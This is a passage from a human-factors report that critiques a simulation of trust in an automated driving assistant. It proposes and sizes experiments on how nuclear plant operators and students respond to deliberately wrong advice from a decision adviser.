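In *When to Trust the Machine*, Hani, Margondai and colleagues (2026) simulated 24,000 people who each made 1,000 decisions using an automated driving assistant. The assistant was right 60, 70 or 90 per cent of the time and gave one of four levels of explanation, from none to a full account of its confidence, reasons and uncertainty.

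Hani and colleagues programmed their simulated people with an average learning rate of 0.10 after a success and 0.30 after an error. They report that trust therefore fell three times faster than it rose. They describe this as confirming that people update trust asymmetrically, but the result follows from the rates they chose, and running the program 24 million times could not test whether real drivers behave that way.

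The main result, that explanations bring trust closer to the assistant's reliability, may also follow largely from the program's rules. Suppose the simulated people used an ordinary delta rule with these learning rates. For an assistant that was right 60 per cent of the time, average trust would settle at

0.6 × 0.10 / (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30) = 0.33.

With full explanations, trust reached 0.58, so the program probably had another rule that moved trust towards the true reliability. Without explanations, trust barely changed in 1,000 decisions, although learning rates of 0.10 and 0.30 should have changed it within the first few. People do not seem to need explanations to learn. The students in the ship-classification experiments revised their estimates of an aid after being told only whether it had been right.

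The reported statistics are weaker than they look. With 24,000 simulated people, almost any difference between conditions is statistically significant, and the researchers could increase the significance by running the program longer. They also report that explanations accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in how well trust matched reliability, but that percentage depends on how much they made the simulated people differ from one another.

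A simulation like this is useful for working out what follows from a set of assumptions. Hani and colleagues call for experiments with people to validate the findings and refine the parameters.

### A direct test

None of the studies described above had a trust simulation and a worksheet predict the same operators' reliance on the same adviser. Such a test could use the tube rupture and the following design:

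1. **Collect data for tuning.** One group of operators uses the adviser in a simulator. The worksheet analysts and the trust modellers receive the same data, so that neither side has an advantage.
2. **Fix the predictions.** Everyone submits their predictions, and the modellers also submit their code, before the main experiment begins. Several analysts should use each worksheet method, given how much they disagreed in the US study. A spreadsheet with two kinds of operator should compete too, because a full simulation is hard to justify if it does no better.
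3. **Vary the order.** A new group of operators receives recommendations 4 and 5, both wrong. Half first receive three pieces of good advice on other tasks, and the rest receive that good advice afterwards. The wrong recommendations stay the same, so a difference between the groups cannot come from one being easier to spot.
4. **Vary the feedback.** Within each group, half see a clear display of the rising level in generator B between the two wrong recommendations. A further group works without an adviser.
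5. **Score the predictions.** Each method gives a probability for each of four outcomes: the operator follows both wrong recommendations, only the first, only the second or neither. It earns a better score the more probability it gave to what happened.

The test should use the same operators for every method, and nobody in the main experiment should have contributed to the tuning data.

### How many runs it would take

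Suppose the researchers want to tell a joint acceptance rate of 0.081, from lasting differences in trust, from the 0.051 expected if the decisions are independent. They accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If p₀ is the lower rate and p₁ the higher, the number of runs is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

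The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent target. With the unrounded rates, 0.0506 and 0.0813, this gives

n = (1.96 × 0.2192 + 0.842 × 0.2732)² / 0.0306² = 464.

In 464 runs, the researchers would expect about 23 operators to follow both recommendations at the lower rate and 38 at the higher rate. In 14 runs, they would expect 0.7 and 1.1.

The international study would have to be 33 times larger to provide 464 runs of one scenario. Each run needs a whole crew because crews decide together, so with three operators per crew and one run per crew, the test would need 1,392 licensed operators. If each crew did four runs, fewer than 150 crews might be enough, even after allowing for the similarity between one crew's runs. But crews would learn something about the adviser from every wrong recommendation, so their later runs would no longer show how a crew responds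 when it first encounters the adviser's errors.

The researchers could use fewer runs if they tested whether the two decisions are linked, instead of comparing the joint rate with a fixed 0.051. They would also use the same runs to estimate how often operators accept each recommendation on its own. About 255 runs would be enough to detect the link in this example.

Other comparisons need very different numbers.

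| Comparison | Joint acceptance rates | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions or lasting differences in trust | 0.051 or 0.081 | 464 |
| Moderate dependence on a worksheet or lasting differences in trust | 0.076 or 0.081 | About 17,000 |
| Wrong advice late or early, if operators start checking below a trust threshold | 0.16 or 0.02 | About 130 |
| Wrong advice late or early, without a threshold | 0.145 or 0.123 | About 7,300 |

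In the second row, if the analyst chooses moderate dependence, the predictions of the trust simulation and the worksheet are too close for any realistic experiment to separate, so it would be hard to prove that the simulation is better in general. The third row is a better target for testing, because a threshold would make the order of good and bad advice matter a great deal. If a test of that size found no difference, researchers could reject such a large threshold effect, but a smaller effect of order might remain.

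### Students and simplified simulators

Students in a simplified simulator could provide enough runs at a reasonable cost. *Using Microworlds to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* (Ulrich, Boring and Mandelli, 2018) reports that psychology undergraduates could operate the Rancor simulator competently after about 40 minutes of training. Each run is also short, and the 40 people in Park and colleagues' study completed six scenarios each. That gave 240 runs, about half the number in the main calculation.

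Ulrich and colleagues also propose deliberately altering the procedures to cause errors, then observing how participants bring the plant back to normal. To study wrong advice, researchers could leave the procedures correct and alter the adviser's recommendations instead.

An experiment in the Rancor simulator would leave out much of what makes a control room difficult. Rancor greatly simplifies the physics, and its automatic protections keep the simulated plant in a state from which the participant can always recover. Participants who know this may accept advice more casually than they would in a real plant. Participants also work alone, whereas one member of a real crew might persuade another to reject a recommendation.

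Students would probably accept wrong advice too often, because they have less experience of tube ruptures than licensed operators and probably less confidence in their own judgement. Patton's experiments linked low self-confidence to greater use of automation. Students also took about 65 per cent longer than professionals to perform physical actions in Rancor, which would leave them less time to check the advice.

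Student experiments are better suited to comparing rules than to estimating HEPs. If students become much more likely to accept wrong advice after receiving good advice, researchers could look for the same pattern in professionals. The average acceptance probability would have to come from licensed crews, and a study of the usual size would estimate it imprecisely. If three of fourteen crews followed a wrong recommendation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 51 per cent.

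Routine training could provide more professional data. The crews in the international study practised the tube-rupture procedure twice a year. If 20 plants with 12 crews each added recommendations 4 and 5 to one session, they would collect 240 runs, close to the 255 needed to test whether the two decisions are linked. The plants would have to hold these sessions close together, before crews could warn their colleagues that the adviser would be wrong.
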